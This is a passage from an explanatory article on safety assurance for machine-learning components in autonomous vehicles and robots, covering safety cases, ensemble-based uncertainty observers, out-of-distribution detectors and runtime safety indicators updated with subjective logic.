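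Measures during operation are meant to catch the remaining errors. The car can compare camera detections with radar data, reject implausible movements, or flag inputs unlike those in training. It can also drive more slowly in certain weather. Burton rates such measures by their diagnostic coverage, the share of a given type of error they catch. If the detector misses one person in 1,000 and the radar comparison catches 90% of those misses, one person in 10,000 is still missed. But the 90%, like the miss rate, comes from a sample, so a change on the road can make both figures wrong at once.

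If all this is not enough, developers turn to design measures, such as redefining the operating context, choosing another learning technique, setting new criteria for the training data, or adjusting the model. They then have to repeat the measurements to see whether the change helped. In an excerpt from an analysis of the pedestrian detector, Burton lists false alarms caused by distributional shift, a difference between the data used in development and the data the detector encounters in use. He gives no design measure for these, only out-of-distribution detection during operation.

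Burton's formula for combining the evidence is, in simplified form:

(E₁ ≥ VT₁ and OT₁ ≥ DC₁) and … and (Eₙ ≥ VTₙ and OTₙ ≥ DCₙ) ⇒ind 1 − λ ≥ AC

For each property k of the model, Eₖ is the test result and VTₖ is the target for it. OTₖ is the share of the corresponding errors that the measures during operation catch, and DCₖ is the share they need to catch. The label "ind" marks the step as inductive, so the evidence makes the conclusion likely but does not prove it. Burton calls this step a "leap of faith" and wants developers to make it as small as possible.

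### The inner loop

In the inner loop, developers collect data, train the model, evaluate it and improve it. Machine-learning teams already do this, but Burton and Herd add a safety analysis to each round. Suppose the tests show that the detector often misses people in wheelchairs. The analysts work out whether this could lead to a collision and what causes the misses. If the cause is that too few training images show wheelchairs, the team adds a requirement about them to its data criteria and starts another round.

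Once there is enough evidence for a safety argument, reviewers examine how much confidence it deserves. If they find gaps, the developers may have to revise the requirements and repeat the loop. The developers can deploy the model only after the reviewers are satisfied.

If the evidence doesn't converge and the detector still falls short after many rounds, Burton and Herd allow the developers to renegotiate the requirements. The developers report the remaining weaknesses to the engineers responsible for the whole car, who may be able to compensate for them. For example, if the car has a second, independent way of perceiving people, the camera's detector might be allowed a higher miss rate. The developers can also narrow the range of situations in which the car operates, or accept that the function will be available less often. Burton expects that for many applications, no convincing argument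 will be possible without such restrictions.

### The outer loop

The outer loop starts with what people learn during operation. Some observations strengthen the assumptions. If the cars have driven for a year on streets with the expected mix of pedestrians, the company may have grounds to relax its restrictions, perhaps by allowing the cars to drive at dusk. Before the company relaxes them, Burton and Herd require it to repeat the assurance process and re-evaluate the argument.

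Other observations contradict the assumptions or reveal an unknown triggering condition. The actual risk may then be higher than estimated in the safety case. Burton and Herd write that this could mean restricting the system or removing it from service until the company has a sufficiently convincing argument that accounts for the new knowledge.

A company that wants to widen operation must therefore produce the safety argument first. When an assumption no longer holds, the company restricts operation before revising the argument, because otherwise the public would bear the extra risk for as long as the new analysis took.

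Burton and Herd also include in the original safety case a claim that the company has adequate procedures for recording data, restricting or halting the system, and deploying updates safely. A company with no means of halting its fleet would have trouble supporting this claim even before deployment. An update that improves one property must not make another unacceptably worse, so a team that retrains the detector on wheelchairs has to check that it still detects children.

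In the diagram from Burton's talk, the two reasons for revising the safety case share the label "Convincing argument cannot be achieved or changes in the environment are detected". This makes sense because in both cases the company has a system without a valid argument. But before release the company can hold the car back, while afterwards it has to take the car off the road.

### What counts as a pedestrian?

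Burton and Herd apply their method to the detector and present the results in a table of doubts about the safety case and possible remedies. One row concerns the claim that developers have defined the detector's input space well enough to make the requirements and data complete. The evidence for this claim includes standard vocabularies for describing traffic scenes, known triggering conditions, and observations from the road.

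Nobody can fully define a pedestrian. A driver would recognise a child in a cardboard robot costume or a man hidden behind the mattress he is carrying, but it is hard to write a definition that includes both and excludes a shop dummy. Developers can describe pedestrians only in qualitative terms, so Burton and Herd rate the uncertainty as potentially severe and possibly amounting to ignorance. They suggest tighter assumptions about the environment, continued observation during operation, and a simpler requirement that the detector find all obstacles, human or not.

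This requirement does not use the category that nobody can define, just as a distance sensor stops the delivery robot for anything solid without classifying it. "Obstacle" also needs a definition, since the car should not stop for steam from a manhole, but size and solidity are easier to specify than what counts as human.

The simpler requirement has drawbacks. A car that brakes for every plastic bag will annoy its passengers and may be hit from behind. The car also needs to predict movement, so developers would probably still want a pedestrian detector, because a child at the kerb may run into the road while a bollard will not. If the detector mistook the child for a bollard, the car might stop too late even though it had detected an obstacle. The remedy reduces the car's dependence on the definition of a pedestrian but does not remove it.

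The same doubt affects other rows of the table. Out-of-distribution detection should flag unusual inputs, but developers who cannot define the usual ones will struggle to say which inputs are unusual. Burton and Herd simply refer back to the pedestrian row for this problem.

### A function simple enough to argue for

The successful safety argument from 2021 concerned a much simpler function. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions*, Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues describe a component that uses microphones in a car's wheel housings to classify the road as dry or not dry. The car adjusts its chassis and powertrain control accordingly. In an earlier version, limits elsewhere in the car kept a wrong classification from doing much harm. The researchers, from Fraunhofer and the carmaker Porsche, wanted to see whether they could relax those limits, which would make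 safety depend more on the classifier.

The only error that matters for safety is classifying a road as dry when it isn't. The opposite error just makes the car drive more cautiously than necessary, so the component can choose "not dry" whenever the evidence is ambiguous.

The learning method is also easy to inspect. During training, it produces a typical sound pattern for a dry road, called a prototype. In use, it compares each new sound with the prototype, roughly as follows:

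classify as dry if ‖x − p(c)‖ ≤ θ

Here x is the set of features extracted from the sound, p is the prototype adjusted for the current context c, and θ is a threshold. Any sound whose features are further than θ from the prototype counts as not dry. Engineers could examine the prototypes and judge whether they were plausible. A slight change in the sound changes the distance only slightly, so the researchers did not have to search for sudden jumps in the output and needed far fewer road tests.

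Even here, the environment was hard to describe. The team identified the tyres, the road surface and the medium the sound travels through as the main influences on the sound. There were too many combinations of their properties to test, so experts selected the ones that mattered. For example, they tested only the smallest and largest tyre sizes. When field tests produced anomalies that the description could not explain, the team extended it. The method had weaknesses, such as difficulty with completely new types of road surface.

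A pedestrian detector has no safe default output equivalent to "not dry". If it reports a pedestrian whenever it is unsure, the car will keep braking in traffic, and if it reports none, the car may hit someone. Its inputs are also far more varied, and engineers cannot inspect a large neural network the way they can inspect a prototype.

Burton and Herd generalise from such differences, arguing that developers who understand their system well may eventually reach sufficient confidence even if the environment is uncertain. A convincing argument may also be possible for an opaque system with a simple, well-defined task. When the environment, the task and the system are all highly uncertain, they considered a convincing argument inconceivable with the methods available in 2023. A neural network that detects pedestrians in open city traffic seems to belong to this group. Restricting it to a few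 well-understood streets could take it out of the group, which is why narrowing the conditions is so important in their procedure.

The people who built the tyre-noise argument, three of whom worked for Porsche, called it "convincing" and recommended that a qualified third party evaluate it. They did not settle how detailed a description of the environment has to be or what statistical result should end the testing.

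### When does the revising stop?

The later papers leave the second question open too. The acceptance criterion is a number, but Burton's cycle ends when the argument is "sufficiently convincing", which he doesn't quantify. Burton and Herd also don't say how much contradictory evidence should reopen a safety case. A single threshold for every system would make little sense, because a suspension system and a driverless car carry different risks. But without any threshold, the decision falls to people who usually want to finish the argument early and put off reopening it.

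Repetition can also produce a passing result by luck. Suppose a detector narrowly fails to meet its acceptance criterion, and has a 5% chance of passing a test anyway. The team retrains it 14 times without improving it and tests each version on new images. The probability that at least one version passes is:

1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51

The team is more likely than not to end up with a passing detector that is no better than the others. A safety case that included only the final test would still look sound. Reusing the same images would be worse, because the developers would learn which ones the detector failed on and tune the model to them. One precaution is to set aside a final test set and report every attempt to pass it.

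If a requirement fails, the team can relax it, much as it can reword a claim that fails in the safety argument. Burton and Herd justify relaxing a requirement when something else compensates, such as redundant perception. A lower speed might also compensate. Changing only the number in the requirement leaves pedestrians in the same danger.

Thresholds for reopening could depend on the type of assumption. A single scooter refutes the assumption that nobody on the pavement moves faster than a jogger, but one rainy afternoon would not necessarily refute the assumption that at most 1% of pedestrians carry umbrellas. For the second type, the company needs to decide how large a share, over how long, would count against the assumption. Safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds tied to particular claims, can provide these numbers. The thresholds are best set before deployment,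 when the company has less to lose from strict values.

### Writing the objections into the case

Thresholds don't help much if the people who write a safety case look only for evidence in its favour. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes writing a safety case as a form of motivated reasoning and calls for "dialectical opponents", people who look for gaps in it. According to *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), confirmation bias in safety cases has contributed to severe accidents.

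Dialectic argument makes objections, called defeaters, part of the safety case. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes that developers search for defeaters systematically and document both the defeaters and the replies. They can even write a counter-case arguing that the system is unsafe. External reviewers can also reduce bias, but they tend to be involved only occasionally, mostly towards the end. A team that records objections from the start is less likely to drift towards an argument that merely passes review.

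*LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes an extension to Goal Structuring Notation that lets authors mark a challenge to part of an argument and show when the challenge has defeated it. A rebutting defeater is a supported counter-argument. For the pedestrian detector, it might be recordings in which the detector missed people in wheelchairs, contrary to the claim that it finds everyone. An undercutting defeater consists of facts that weaken the argument in another way. For instance, if the test images came from the same streets as the training images, the detector may still be good, but the test is weaker evidence of that.

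This method can become a formality too. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that the search for defeaters can itself suffer from confirmation bias and become superficial without a systematic process. A team could raise a dozen weak objections, answer them all and appear thorough. *Defeater Cards* (2026) calls such objections "confidence-inflating" defeaters, and proposes that authors record why they included or dismissed each defeater and the assumptions they relied on.

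These records would be especially useful for reopening a safety case. Suppose a reviewer had asked about scooters, and the delivery company had dismissed the objection because the council banned scooters from the pavement. If the company had recorded that reason, anyone who heard about the new rule could have found the objection and revived it. If it had recorded only "not applicable", the next reviewer would have had to think of scooters again. A company could also record each failed version of the detector as an objection it must answer for the next version, which would make it harder to report one pass and hide 13 failures.

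Dialectic argument can raise an objection only if someone thinks of it. Choosing opponents who know different things from the developers can make that more likely. Someone who attends council meetings might have been more useful to the delivery company than another expert on neural networks.

### Causal models of the environment

Burton has since returned to the problem with Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (2025), a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium. They analyse why safety arguments for autonomous systems remain uncertain and identify extensions to conventional methods. They claim only that combining these extensions "may go some way" to reducing the gaps, and this caution is probably justified.

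In related work, Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026) propose a more formal way to describe the environment in *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*. Developers would represent the conditions for safe operation in a model that people can interpret and machines can verify. The model combines fixed constraints, probabilities and causal relationships, and it can support hazard analysis, the derivation of safety requirements, and monitoring during operation.

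In a structural causal model, an equation relates each variable to its causes. To predict the effect of a change, an analyst sets one variable to a new value and recalculates the variables that depend on it. Zou (2026) explains why correlations are not enough in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*. A predictive model may learn that collisions are more common when visibility is poor, but engineers need to know how safety changes when visibility itself deteriorates or the sensors become less reliable.

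The umbrellas can illustrate this. The robot's detector missed 10% of people under umbrellas and 0.1% of everyone else, so if U is the share of people under umbrellas, the miss rate is:

miss rate = 0.001 + 0.099 × U

In the company's data, umbrellas appear only when it rains, so a model based on correlations could predict the miss rate from the weather alone. One hot August, 30% of people carry umbrellas as sunshades. The weather-based model predicts a miss rate of about 0.1% because the weather is dry. An analyst with the causal equation sets U to 0.3 and gets about 3.1%. If the analyst has also modelled braking, they can calculate that the stopping distance hasn't changed, because it depends on whether the ground is wet and not on the umbrellas. The company would then know to reopen the detection claim but not the braking claim.

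The analyst could do this only because the model already contained umbrellas. In *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that better calibration cannot recover a hazard that the model does not represent. They call this structural epistemic uncertainty, which includes missing variables and incorrect relationships. They want the system to check during operation whether its critical assumptions still hold, and to gather more information, wait or abandon an action when the evidence is insufficient. Such checks could reveal that umbrellas are more common than expected, but they could not detect scooters if the causal model had no variable for them.

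## A simulated robot that meets an unknown obstacle

In 2023, Eilers, Burton and colleagues tried a monitor that needs no causal model of the environment (*Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*). They trained several versions of the software that steers a simulated robot, put an unfamiliar obstacle in the robot's way, and tested whether disagreement between the versions could serve as a warning. They also used the results to demonstrate the inner loop of measuring a system and improving it.

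### Training on a grid

The robot moves on a grid of 10 by 10 squares, one square up, down, left or right at each step, and has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. A program called an agent controls it and learns by reinforcement learning: the agent tries actions, receives rewards and penalties, and gradually chooses the actions that earn the most more often. The researchers trained each agent for one million steps with 10 randomly placed obstacles. For the tests, they placed familiar obstacles in a line across the middle of the grid, with the goal at the end of the line, and added one obstacle of a type that no agent had encountered.

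An agent of this kind outputs an action in every situation, even when its training gives it no basis for choosing one. It may steer into the new obstacle, and nothing in the output shows that this action is less reliable than any other.

An ensemble of separately trained agents can reveal the problem. The agents should have learned much the same thing about situations that the training covered well, but in other situations their choices depend on chance events in training and tend to differ. Researchers often measure this disagreement through Q-values, an agent's estimates of the total reward it will collect after each action. If the estimates vary widely across the ensemble, a backup controller can take over. Eilers and colleagues wanted a measure that also works when nobody can read the Q-values, for instance because the agents are sealed components, so their observer needs only the action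 that each agent chooses.

### Counting votes

The observer cannot calculate a variance from the actions themselves, because "up" and "left" have no average. Eilers, Schmoeller da Roza and Roscher (2022), in *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation with overlapping alternative Predictions*, had proposed counting how many agents choose each action and taking the variance of the counts, which they call the action count variance.

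Suppose there are five agents (the number is invented). Five votes spread over four actions give a mean of 1.25 votes per action. If all five agents choose "up", the action count variance is:

[ (5 − 1.25)² + 3 × (0 − 1.25)² ] / 4 = 18.75 / 4 ≈ 4.69

The same calculation for other votes gives:

| Up | Down | Left | Right | Action count variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.69 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.69 |
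| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.19 |

A high value means the agents agree, and a low value means they disagree and uncertainty is high. The observer raises an alarm when the value falls below a threshold, say 2.

The 3–2 split shows how the observer can raise a false alarm. If the goal lies diagonally up and to the right, going up first is as good as going right first, so well-trained agents may disagree although neither route is dangerous. Maps of the uncertainty at each robot position show high uncertainty along the diagonals leading to the goal and in the square to the left of the line of obstacles, where the robot can go round either way. A threshold of 1 would prevent the false alarm in the example, but the observer would then also miss an unknown obstacle that split the agents 3–2.

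### Subtracting the harmless disagreement

The researchers' correction, "delta to in-distribution", compares the situation with a familiar one. ("In-distribution" means similar to the training data.) The observer replaces the unknown obstacle with a known one in the same place, collects the agents' votes again and calculates:

delta = (action count variance with the known obstacle) − (action count variance with the unknown obstacle)

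If the robot is on a diagonal, far from the obstacle, the agents split 3–2 whether the obstacle is known or unknown, so the delta is 0 and there is no alarm. Next to the obstacle, all five agents might steer up around a known one but split 2–1–1–1 over the unknown one. The delta is then 4.69 − 0.19 = 4.5, a strong signal.

After the subtraction, the researchers' maps showed a patch of uncertainty around the unknown obstacle, though the patch had blurred edges. They repeated the test with the obstacle near the top of the grid, where the agents already disagreed about routes, and used the same subtraction to make the obstacle stand out.

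The formula measures how the agents' votes are spread across actions but not which action wins, so it can't detect an error that all the agents share. For example, all five agents might steer up around a known obstacle but drive right, into an unknown one, because it resembles empty floor. The action count variance would be 4.69 in both cases, so the delta would be 0 and the observer would give no warning.

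### Three versions and a target

To measure the benefit, the researchers tested every possible position of the unknown obstacle and the robot. A missed hazard is a case in which the robot would hit the obstacle without an alarm. A false alarm does no direct harm but slows the robot down.

| | No observer | Basic observer | Observer with subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed hazards per thousand | 41.61 | 3.86 | 2.45 |
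| False alarms | None | 11.49% | 11.22% |

The researchers tuned the two observers to nearly the same false alarm rate so that their missed hazards could be compared. According to these figures, the robot alone misses about 17 times as many hazards as the observer with subtraction, and the basic observer misses about 1.6 times as many. The paper's text gives factors of about 20 and 1.75, which don't match its table. Either way, most of the improvement comes from the basic observer, which cuts missed hazards by a factor of almost 11.

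Eilers and colleagues then assume an acceptance criterion of fewer than 3 missed hazards per thousand. The robot alone fails, so the developers add the basic observer. The robot still fails, so they add the subtraction, and it passes. The paper leaves a third round, which could reduce the false alarms, to future work.

This clearly illustrates the inner loop, but the pass itself means little, because the researchers offer the target only as an example while discussing their results. With a target of 4 per thousand, the basic observer would have passed too, and with a target of 2 per thousand, both would have failed.

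The results also depend on settings other than the alarm threshold, including the size of the area around the obstacle in which any alarm counts as correct, and the share of agents that must be about to hit the obstacle before the case counts as a hazard. The researchers tuned these settings in the same experiment that produced the reported figures, so the observers might do worse on a new layout. They also assumed that the robot avoids the obstacle whenever there is an alarm, without simulating how. A real robot might get the alarm too late or swerve into something else.

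### Who tells the observer what is unknown?

In the simulation, the researchers know which obstacle is unfamiliar because they put it there. On a real pavement, the software would have to identify the scooter as the unknown object and choose a familiar substitute before it could calculate the delta. Software that could do this would already have discovered that something was new, but the delta could still help it judge whether the new object affects the robot's decision at that spot. Eilers and colleagues list the search for a suitable substitute as future work.

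The basic observer doesn't need this information. The experiment therefore supports the more modest conclusion that disagreement between agents can reveal some of what their training left out.

Eilers and colleagues describe their observer as a way to indicate ontological uncertainty. The agents had not learned about the obstacle, but the people running the test had chosen it, so this single case is weak evidence about obstacles that nobody has thought of. The researchers sketch a safety argument for the robot and acknowledge doubts of this kind, including an incomplete description of the environment and tests that don't cover unknown cases. They say that more realistic applications are needed to establish whether such evidence is rigorous enough for certification.

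*Towards Safety Assurance of Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Schmoeller Roza, Hadwiger and colleagues, was presented at the same 2023 workshop and describes an observer that detects uncertainty without anyone specifying which object is new. A simulated warehouse vehicle that steers by camera trained among blue and dark red obstacles, then met green ones of other shapes. A separate neural network had learned to compress and reconstruct images of the familiar warehouse. It reconstructed the green obstacles badly, and the observer treated this as a sign of uncertainty.

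In about 70 test runs, very few of those without a crash showed high uncertainty. Uncertainty was high in some of the runs that ended in a crash, but others gave no such warning. The researchers suggest several reasons for the missing warnings, such as a poorly trained agent, an inaccurate detector, or a collision with an ordinary wall. The network also failed to reproduce the floor's texture fully, which hardly mattered in the test but would matter if the hazard were a patch of oil or a hole.

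### Tests that the developers cannot see

Developers can reduce the risk of tuning a system to its own test by having other people design the test. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, including Burton, 2025) includes this precaution in AMLAS-RL, which adapts an existing method for assuring machine learning to reinforcement learning. AMLAS-RL has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the safety argument, and developers may have to return to an earlier stage if a later one fails.

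The data stage needed the most adaptation. This stage produces datasets for an ordinary image classifier. A reinforcement learning agent generates its own data by acting, so in AMLAS-RL the stage produces plans for training, internal testing and verification. An independent team writes the verification plan and doesn't show it to the developers during development.

The example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in zones that could damage its cargo. The vehicle passed the developers' own tests. The verification team then ran 500 trials from random positions and 250 in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle:

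| | Requirement | Random start | Start near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Time in unsafe zones | At most 20 timesteps | 15.51 on average | 23.48 on average |
| Hits the obstacle | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle failed two of its three requirements when it started from the difficult positions. Imrie and colleagues advise going back to the data stage to re-evaluate the plans.

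With 250 trials, the 95% confidence interval around 57.6% is about six percentage points either way, so the shortfall could be due to chance. The pass at 60.8% could also be due to chance, since its interval is about four points either way. The requirement on unsafe zones is that the vehicle will not stay longer than 20 timesteps, but the reported test result is an average. Many trips could exceed 20 timesteps with an average of 15.51, so even the random trials don't establish the claim.

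AMLAS-RL addresses a different gap from the grid experiment. Its verification team found a weakness by putting a familiar obstacle in an awkward place, and the example vehicle never met an unfamiliar one. For surprises after release, AMLAS-RL provides a log of erroneous behaviour, which records sequences of states because the cause of a single bad action may lie many steps earlier. The log was not used for the example vehicle, which failed verification and so never reached the deployment stage.

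### New inputs and dangerous inputs

Out-of-distribution detectors flag new inputs, but developers writing a safety case need to know which inputs lead to harm. In their University of York review, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) criticise researchers who treat familiar inputs as safe and unfamiliar ones as unsafe. A system can handle an unfamiliar situation safely, although its safety case does not guarantee that it will.

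In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) separate three tasks for monitors: checking that the system is within its operational design domain, detecting inputs unlike the training data, and detecting inputs on which the model fails. Drawing on earlier work by Guerin and colleagues, they call novelty at best a rough proxy for model errors. For example, the delivery robot might recognise a person in a carnival costume even though its training images contained no such costumes, and miss a person under an umbrella even though some of the images showed umbrellas. A perfect novelty detector would then stop the robot unnecessarily for the person in the costume and fail to stop it for the person under the umbrella.

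*Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by several of the grid experiment's researchers, compared detectors for reinforcement learning and found it difficult to distinguish harmless new events from potentially unsafe ones. It also found that standard evaluations can be misleading, depending on how evaluators define "unknown". If any change in the environment counts, a detector can score well by reacting to changes that don't affect safety.

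Haider and colleagues want developers to start from the operational design domain and work out how unknown events could show up in the task before choosing a detector, a threshold and a fallback. Doing nothing is a sufficient fallback in some applications. A delivery robot can usually stop and wait, but not when it is halfway across a road.

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) presents a detector that is guaranteed to detect unfamiliar situations at a confidence level chosen in advance. Even with this guarantee, developers have to show which of these situations are dangerous.

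### How well the detectors work

Ensembles have strong competitors even as novelty detectors. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared 15 detectors on six simulated tasks, such as landing a spacecraft and making a humanoid robot walk. They trained ten agents per task and introduced four types of fault: noisy sensors, missing readings, a sudden shift in the readings, and a stuck actuator.

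Their ensemble consists of networks that predict the next state, so the results don't directly test action count variance. With its threshold set to catch 95% of anomalous moments, the ensemble raised false alarms at 34.5% of normal moments. At the same detection rate, the best detector, which compares each change of state with what it learned from normal runs, raised them at 12.8%. With less sensitive thresholds that gave false alarms at about 5% of normal moments, the ensemble took an average of 27.1 steps to react to a fault and the best detector took 11.1.

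Such delays can matter as much as missed detections. If a step lasted a tenth of a second, a scooter at 20 km/h would travel about 15 metres before the ensemble reacted and about 6 metres before the best detector did. Both distances exceed the five-metre range of the delivery robot's sensor.

Mittag and colleagues also show how easily a test can overstate a detector's performance. They labelled the later part of fault-free runs "anomalous", and eight of the 15 detectors, including their own, appeared to detect the difference because their scores drift during a normal run. The researchers therefore compared each faulty run with a matching fault-free run at the same moment. In a pilot study with one agent and without this precaution, giving the detector information about the agent's actions had seemed to raise its performance score by 0.09, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In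 the full study, the gain was 0.01, so a safety case that relied on the pilot would have overstated the benefit ninefold.

False alarms also limit what a company can conclude from a single alarm. Suppose one moment in 1,000 is anomalous, and the best detector runs at the setting that catches 95% of anomalies. In a million moments, it would raise 950 correct alarms and about 128,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct. Mittag and colleagues warn that false alarms can train operators to ignore alerts. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would miss more faults.

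Hodge and colleagues write that detection can trigger retraining and an update of the safety case. With error rates like these, a company could not reopen its safety case at every alarm. It would do better to look for clusters of alarms, such as fifty in a week on a street that used to have five, and send someone to find out what has changed there.

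## Monitors that test a safety case during operation

If a detector raises fifty alarms in a week on one street, the company can tell that something there has changed, but not which part of its safety case is now in doubt. To identify that part, engineers have to connect field measurements to particular claims before the alarms start. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed this in 2015 under the name "dynamic safety cases". *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) builds on the idea. Engineers identify the sources of uncertainty in an argument, then analyse operational data and update their confidence in the related claims while the system is in use. Burton and Herd's outer loop needs this kind of monitoring because people revise an assumption only after they notice that it has failed.

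### Measurements tied to claims

The usual tool comes from UL 4600, an American standard for the safety of autonomous products. A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim, whose violation counts as evidence against that claim. Deliveries per hour would be an ordinary performance indicator, since a robot can be slow without being dangerous. For the delivery robot, a set of SPIs might look like this (the thresholds are invented):

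| Statement in the safety case | Measurement | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody on the pavement moves faster than a jogger | Speed of the fastest person tracked each day | Above 11 km/h |
| The robot detects any person within five metres | People missed in a sample of video that staff check | More than 3 in 1,000 |
| The robot stops within one metre | Longest stop from top speed | Above 1 m |
| The robot does not hit people | Contacts with people | Any |

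Under UL 4600, contacts with people are a lagging indicator, which measures harm directly but only after it has happened. The other rows list leading indicators, which can give an earlier warning, but the company has to argue that they are related to harm. Herd and Heinemann would put leading and lagging indicators under separate sub-claims to avoid counting the same problem twice.

Engineers still have to decide what to measure. Richard Hawkins and Philippa Ryan Conmy proposed in 2023 that engineers go through the safety argument, identify challenges to each claim that could arise during operation, and define the counter-evidence that would trigger each challenge. This continues the search for defeaters after release.

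In a purely qualitative safety case, a violation either refutes the claim or leaves it unchanged. That is too coarse for the video sample, where fifty missed people in 1,000 should have more effect than four. A long run without violations also has no effect on the argument until somebody reviews it. Herd and his colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems therefore use a calculus called subjective logic to attach numbers to the claims.

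### Turning counts into an opinion

In subjective logic, an opinion about a claim has three parts that add up to 1: belief that the claim is true, disbelief, and uncertainty. Engineers can calculate them from r successes and s failures:

- belief b = r / (r + s + W)
- disbelief d = s / (r + s + W)
- uncertainty u = W / (r + s + W)

W is usually 2 and determines how much evidence it takes to reduce the uncertainty. With no data, the uncertainty is 1. After eight successes and no failures, belief is 0.8 and uncertainty 0.2, and after 98 successes they are 0.98 and 0.02. To get a single expected probability, engineers normally add half the uncertainty to the belief. A coin that has landed heads in half of a million tosses and a coin that has never been tossed both have an expected probability of 0.5, but the opinion about the first has almost no uncertainty, while the opinion about the second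 has an uncertainty of 1.

Each opinion also corresponds to a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible success rates, from which engineers can calculate a confidence interval. *Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) does this for a neural network that recognises German traffic signs. The network found 470 of 480 construction signs, a recall of about 98%. The resulting opinion was 0.975 belief, 0.021 disbelief and 0.004 uncertainty, with a 95% confidence interval from 95.6% to 99.1%.

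That interval reflects only the number of images. To include doubts about the measurement, Herd and Burton use trust discounting. If t is the belief that the measurement is trustworthy, they multiply belief and disbelief by t and add the remainder to the uncertainty. They took t = 0.995 from a test of whether the network's confidence matched its accuracy. This widened the interval to between 94% and 99.4%, and they advise using 94% as the cautious estimate. They then varied the share of relevant conditions the dataset covered, and the interval widened quickly even at 99% coverage.

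In another example from Burton and Herd, with far more data, a detector passes 39,800 tests and fails 200, so its recall is 99.5%, above the 98% target. Accounting for doubts about the labels and the data lowers the estimate to 98.76%, and the lower confidence bound falls below the target.

Under the discounting rule above, a trust value of 98.5% is enough to lower 99.5% to 98.76%. The resulting opinion is about as uncertain as one based on 130 tests, even though the counts from 40,000 tests alone leave a margin of error of less than 0.1 percentage points. Running ten times as many tests would hardly change the result, but checking the labels could, because that raises t.

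The outcome therefore depends heavily on t, and for many doubts nobody has a measurement from which to derive t. Herd and Burton acknowledge that researchers still need to find out how well the discounted distributions match the actual uncertainty.

### A cone detector in simulated roadworks

Herd and Heinemann apply the same arithmetic to a system in operation. Their example, tested in a driving simulator, is a function that helps a car recognise roadworks on a highway, using a neural network that detects traffic cones. In tests before deployment, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106, so its recall was 95.66%, and the opinion about the claim was 0.9558 belief, 0.0434 disbelief and 0.0008 uncertainty. Herd and Heinemann added more uncertainty by hand, in case the dataset was worse than they knew.

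During the drive, a monitor checks each camera frame. If the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance, the frame counts as a violation. The monitor groups the frames into windows of ten and turns each window's successes and failures into an opinion. A window with no violations gives 0.83 belief and 0.17 uncertainty. A window with two violations gives 0.67 belief, 0.17 disbelief and 0.17 uncertainty.

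The monitor then updates the opinion about the claim:

ω′ = ¬ω(SPI) ⊠ (ω ⊕ ω(SPI))

Here ω is the old opinion about the claim, ω′ is the new one, and ω(SPI) is the opinion from the latest window. ⊕ adds the window's evidence to the old evidence. ¬ swaps belief and disbelief, which gives an opinion on whether the indicator was violated. ⊠ applies a penalty by moving belief in the claim to disbelief, in proportion to the belief in a violation.

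Without the penalty, a violation would barely affect a claim with a long record. Adding a window with two violations to the 2,440 test results would lower the belief only from 0.9558 to 0.9551. If the penalty moves a sixth of the belief, matching the 0.17 above, the belief falls to about 0.80. Herd and Heinemann chose the penalty because they want confidence to grow slowly and drop at once, and they call their method non-Bayesian. With the penalty, the belief no longer estimates how often the detector works and is closer to an alarm level.

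In one simulated drive the network missed several cones, probably because some of them were hidden from view. Belief in the claim fell and then recovered slowly over the following windows. The researchers also compared three other stretches of driving:

- With repeated violations, a high but uncertain belief turned into a lower and more certain one.
- Without violations, belief rose and uncertainty shrank.
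- On a short drive at night, some uncertainty remained because the monitor had collected too little evidence. Herd and Heinemann conclude that more data is needed before anyone can form a confident opinion.

The details of the monitor matter as much as the logic. Frames without cones count as successes, so a long drive on an empty road would raise confidence in the cone detector. When only one cone is in range, missing it is already a violation. If the network missed 4.3% of cones at random, as in the tests, about 36% of such windows would contain a violation and lower the belief, even though nothing had changed. Herd and Heinemann write that thresholds may need extensive tuning in real applications.

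The simulator also supplies the true position of every cone. On a real road, the detector's output doesn't show which cones it missed, so the company would need to compare that output with another source, such as a second sensor, a map of current roadworks, or staff who check recordings. Each of these sources also has errors.

### Choosing an alarm threshold

Many indicators count rare events, and then the company has to decide how many are too many. Suppose a claim about a driverless car allows one emergency stop per 10,000 km. If stops are independent and the car is exactly at the permitted rate, the probability of three or more in 10,000 km is:

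1 − e⁻¹ (1 + 1 + 1/2) ≈ 0.08

Three stops are three times the permitted number, yet they occur by chance about 8% of the time. Three stops in 5,000 km are stronger evidence. The expected number is then 0.5, and the probability is:

1 − e^(−0.5) (1 + 0.5 + 0.125) ≈ 0.014

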